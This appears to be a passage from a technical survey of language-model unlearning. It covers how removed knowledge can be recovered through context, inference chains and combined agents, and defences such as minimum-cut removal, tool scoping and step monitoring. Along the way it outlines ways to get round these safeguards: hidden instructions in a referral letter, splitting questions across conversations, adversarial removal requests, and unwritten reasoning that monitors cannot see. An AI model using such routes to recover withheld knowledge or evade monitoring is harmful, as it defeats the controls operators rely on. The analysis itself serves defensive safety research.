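The same paper also tested a single prompt that gave two true answers about the forgotten author and then asked a different question. A correct reply has to come from the weights, so this attack mostly exposes incomplete unlearning. It doesn't test the claim in *UnUnlearning*, which is about knowledge that the weights no longer hold. A method that corrects the model's output scores on every request resisted both attacks, but someone with the weights could skip the correction.

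How much the argument matters in practice depends on how much the user has to supply. A user can explain what a tiger is in a few words, but a difficult laboratory procedure might take many pages, and a user who could write them would already have much of what the model was supposed to withhold. The user also has to supply the material through the context window, where the operator can inspect it.

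### Facts that follow from other facts

A model can also recover a missing fact without help from the user. In *Breaking Chains*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2024) studied questions that take several steps, such as "What is the birthplace of Tesla's CEO?" A model that has forgotten who runs Tesla should fail this question, even if it still knows where Elon Musk was born. They removed about 500 facts with negative preference optimisation, while also training the model further on facts to keep. The table gives the share of questions for which the model ranked the right answer first.

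| | Llama-3.1-8B, before → after (%) | Phi-3.5-mini, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct questions about removed facts | 99.2 → 66.8 | 89.1 → 36.6 |
| Multi-step questions that depend on them | 98.1 → 90.0 | 81.4 → 88.5 |

The result for Llama is weak evidence, because the model retained two thirds of the facts that were meant to be removed. Phi had lost most of them but did better on the multi-step questions than before, perhaps because of the further training. Some of those answers may have been lucky. When asked which continent a French sports team's country is in, the original Llama model wrongly named the United Kingdom as the country but still answered "Europe".

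Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, give a definition of unlearning that takes inference into account. Let K be the facts a model knows, R a set of logical rules, and U the facts that unlearning removes. The deductive closure Ω(K, R) contains everything in K and everything that follows from it by repeated use of the rules. The model has deeply unlearned a fact k if

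k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R)

where K \ U means the facts that remain. Take the fact that Camila's child is Wyatt. If the model still knows that Camila's husband is Xavier and that Wyatt's father is Xavier, the rules in this test give the fact back. The developer has to remove at least one of those two as well, and either will do.

Wu and colleagues taught four models 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 invented people, then tried to remove one relationship at a time. Removing a relationship so that the model couldn't deduce it from the facts that remained could require removing more than ten facts. None of the four unlearning methods could remove at least 80% of the facts it needed to while keeping at least 80% of the others. The best result was gradient ascent on Llama-2-7B, which kept 77% of the others. Most of the damage was to other family relationships, while biographical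 facts such as jobs and birthplaces survived better.

Real facts don't come with a complete set of rules, so Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, used another language model as a judge. They removed facts about real people and places from two models, collected the related facts that each model still affirmed, and had the judge rate how strongly these implied the removed fact. For example, unlearning might remove the fact that Mount Fuji is a volcano but leave the facts that it has a crater at the summit and that volcanic activity forms craters. In most of their tests, unlearning looked at least 20% less effective by this measure than when they asked about the removed fact directly.

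Because the judge did the reasoning, this measures what a capable attacker could work out from the model's answers, even if the model itself might not be able to. Wei and colleagues also found that methods that left neighbouring knowledge intact mostly left the supporting facts intact too. The most effective run on Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.94 out of 1, but the model then gave the same answers as before to only 61% of questions about neighbouring facts.

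Filtering the training data has a similar weakness, because the remaining documents may contain hints. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) trained models on scattered evidence, such as the distances between an unnamed city and other cities. A model could then say that the city was Paris and use this to answer further questions, without writing out any reasoning. Other models, trained on individual coin tosses, inferred whether the coin was biased. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) studies a related ability, in which a model uses facts from earlier training to explain later examples. Inferring a city's name or a coin's bias is much simpler than inferring a hazardous procedure, but a developer can't assume that a model lacks a fact just because no document states it.

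### Cutting the supporting facts

If related facts can restore a missing one, a developer could remove some of those too. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, choose which to remove by treating the facts as a graph, with people or things as points and facts as the lines between them. Their method, DUMIC, works in three stages:

1. **Search.** Starting from the subject of the target fact, it asks the model for related facts and looks for chains that lead to the object. It also reads names from the model's internal layers that don't appear in its answers.
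2. **Select.** A language model discards chains that don't really support the target, and DUMIC measures the original model's confidence in each remaining fact.
3. **Sever.** It finds the cheapest set of facts that breaks every chain, then unlearns them together with the target.

The third stage uses a standard calculation called a minimum cut. The cost of removing a fact t is the model's confidence u(t) in it, so the method prefers to keep what the model knows well. Among all sets C that contain at least one fact from every chain, it chooses the one with the lowest total:

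minimise Σ_{t∈C} u(t)

Suppose the developer wants the model to forget that Ron and Ginny Weasley, two characters in the Harry Potter books, are siblings. The graph has four people, and the confidence figures are invented.

| Supporting fact | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Arthur is Ron's father | 0.5 |
| Molly is Ron's mother | 0.9 |
| Arthur is Ginny's father | 0.9 |
| Molly is Ginny's mother | 0.6 |
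| Arthur and Molly are married | 0.8 |

Four chains of facts connect Ron to Ginny: through Arthur alone, through Molly alone, and through both parents in either order. A simple approach would remove the weakest fact from each of the two short chains, so that the model no longer stores who Ron's father or Ginny's mother is. This carries a penalty of 1.1 but leaves one chain intact. In that chain, Molly is Ron's mother, she is married to Arthur, and Arthur is Ginny's father, which strongly suggests that Ron and Ginny are siblings.

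| Facts removed, besides the target | Cost | Chains left |
|---|---|---|
| Ron's father, Ginny's mother | 1.1 | 1 |
| Ron's father, Ron's mother | 1.4 | 0 |
| Ginny's father, Ginny's mother | 1.5 | 0 |
| Ron's father, Ginny's mother, the marriage | 1.9 | 0 |
| Ron's mother, Ginny's father, the marriage | 2.6 | 0 |

The minimum cut removes both of Ron's parents, so hiding one relationship also leaves the model unable to say who his mother or father is, although nobody objected to those facts.

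Wang and colleagues tested DUMIC on 100 Harry Potter facts in each of two models. The table gives their results with negative preference optimisation. The first score for each model measures how far unlearning weakened the supporting chains, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The second is the share of answers that stayed the same for questions about neighbouring facts.

| Facts removed | Qwen3.5-27B: chains weakened | Qwen3.5-27B: neighbours kept | Gemma 4 31B: chains weakened | Gemma 4 31B: neighbours kept |
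|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target only | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.90 |
| Target and all supporting facts found | 0.97 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Target and minimum cut | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

Removing every supporting fact badly damaged Gemma, which also scored zero on a reasoning test. The minimum cut avoided this and still weakened the chains more than removing the target alone. But these scores are averages over all chains, and an attacker needs only one intact chain to recover the fact. In the Weasley example, the simple approach breaks three of the four chains (75%), but the fact still follows from the fourth.

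DUMIC also can't cut chains it doesn't find. On Gemma it found 1,376 valid chains, whereas a search of a reference graph built from the books found 2,794. It became less effective with more targets. Averaged over five unlearning methods on Qwen, the score fell from 0.99 for 50 targets to 0.73 for 200, and a subject such as virology contains far more than 200 facts. The score comes from the model's answers to multiple-choice questions, so it doesn't show whether the model has lost the facts or only suppressed them.

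The fact graph may also understate the damage to other knowledge. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* that a model can store two unrelated things in overlapping ways, so that unlearning one damages the other. They describe how someone could exploit this by sending a provider legitimate removal requests chosen to harm the model's knowledge of a third party. Removing more supporting facts creates more chances for this kind of damage to happen by accident.

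### One skill with two uses

Some harmful uses require only knowledge and skills that the legitimate use also requires. Suppose a model reviews a program and finds that it copies incoming messages into memory without checking their length. The program's owner can use this finding to add the missing check, but an attacker can use the same finding to send a message that is too long and perhaps take control of the computer.

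The training data therefore has no boundary between finding flaws to repair them and finding flaws to exploit them. Let x be a piece of code and y a description of its flaw. A model learns to find flaws by learning to predict y from x, and neither x nor y shows whether someone will repair the flaw or exploit it. A classifier that sees only x and y can't put the repairer's examples in the retain set and the attacker's in the forget set, because they are the same examples. Filtering, unlearning and removable modules all depend on dividing the data this way. Similarly, in the tiger example, a developer who removed "big" and "striped" to get rid of tigers would also lose zebras.

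*Deep Ignorance* acknowledges that defining acceptable behaviour usually leaves grey areas around dual-use skills, which attackers can exploit. The paper avoids this problem by using the existing WMDP questions as its target. That was reasonable for testing whether filtering works, but a developer of a security tool has to decide what behaviour is acceptable.

A developer might try to draw the line later in the process, by letting a model write patches for software flaws but not exploits. Patches and exploits are different kinds of text, so a model could in principle learn to write one and not the other. This would slow some attackers down, but it would also hurt defenders, who write exploits to prove that a flaw is real and to check that a patch works. A description of the flaw would also still be useful to an attacker who can write the exploit without help.

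The overlap is a problem only for deployments that need the skill. The appointment assistant doesn't need it, so its developer can try to remove the whole skill and accept some loss in general programming. For the hospital's security team, it makes more sense to restrict what the model can work on. The team's agent could have a permission token for the hospital's own source code and a test copy of its servers, but not for any other system. The hospital would still have to control who sees the agent's reports, because a flaw in a widely used software library affects everyone who uses that library.

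### Two agents that each have half

Suppose the hospital builds two agents for its software work. The reviewer finds flaws in code but can't write working programs. The programmer writes good code to a specification but can't find flaws. The hospital tests each agent separately and concludes that neither could attack its patient records server. Then somebody connects them so the programmer can act on the reviewer's reports. A detailed report on a flaw in the server is close to a specification for an attack, so the programmer can use it to write one.

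The definition of deep unlearning extends naturally to this case. Let K₁ and K₂ be what the two agents know, R the inferences they can make, and a the knowledge of how to carry out the attack. The hospital has checked that

a ∉ Ω(K₁, R) and a ∉ Ω(K₂, R)

but once the agents can exchange messages, what matters is whether

a ∈ Ω(K₁ ∪ K₂, R)

The hospital can't find that out by testing each agent separately, so it has to test them together. It also has to repeat the test whenever it adds a third agent or changes which agents can communicate.

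Blocking messages between the two agents might not be enough. Both may have access to a shared folder or a bug tracker, and an employee who uses both agents can copy text from one to the other. The hospital is again looking for a minimum cut, this time in a graph of agents, files and people, with a line for each channel between them. If it relies on cutting the lines between the agents, it has to find all of them.

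The last connection, from the agents' programs to the records server, is usually the easiest to cut. If neither agent has a permission token that lets its programs connect to the server, an attack program can't reach the server from inside the system, however the agents came to write it. Like the attenuated calendar token, this works because the harm would be an action on something the hospital controls. When the dangerous product is text, such as a laboratory procedure or an exploit for somebody else's server, a person can use it elsewhere. The hospital then has to decide who may use both agents and keep a record of what passes between them.

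An agent with unrestricted web search can look up knowledge its developer removed, so nobody has to paste it into the prompt. If the instructions come from text hidden in a referral letter, the agent could find and use that knowledge with no skilled person involved. A tool that passes questions to an unrestricted language model would undo the scoping almost entirely. The agent's tools therefore need to be scoped too. For the hospital's public assistant, this could mean a search limited to the hospital's own leaflets and no access to other models.

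### Effort and observation

Restricting what a model stores can still help, even if the model can look up or work out the same answer. A model that remembers an answer can give it at once, but one that has to search for it or combine several facts may fail at any step. If a task takes four steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time, independently of the others, it completes the task 41% of the time. The operator can also monitor the extra steps, such as search queries, messages between agents and written reasoning. Shumailov and colleagues ask who should be responsible when one person's harmless fact completes somebody else's dangerous inference, and records of these steps could help answer that.

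Choi and colleagues provide some direct evidence that checking the steps works. Their method, MUNCH, uses GPT-4o to split a question into simpler ones, which the original model answers. The system then measures how unlikely each answer is under the unlearned model. If any score is above a threshold, the answer to the full question probably depends on a removed fact, and the system declines to reply. With the Llama model in the earlier table, this cut success on multi-step questions about removed facts from 90.0% to 7.4%. Success on other multi-step questions also fell, from 95.4% to 86.2%.

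MUNCH needs the original model, which still contains everything the developer wanted to remove. Choi and colleagues concede that the method doesn't erase anything from the weights. In practice, MUNCH also keeps a list of the forgotten facts to recognise questions about them quickly. Both the model and the list are acceptable on a provider's own servers if users can't reach them.

Observation fails when the operator cannot see the important steps. The models in *Connecting the Dots* made their inferences without writing anything down, so an operator watching their reasoning would have seen only the conclusion. A patient attacker can also ask ordinary questions in separate conversations and do the last step alone, as the judge did in the test by Wei and colleagues. Even a correct refusal can help an attacker by confirming that a particular recipe is worth pursuing.

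The protection also depends heavily on who runs the model. A provider can limit how many attempts a user makes, compare requests across conversations, and suspend an account that keeps asking for pieces of the same procedure. Someone who has downloaded the weights faces only the extra effort, and can try as often as they like without anyone noticing.
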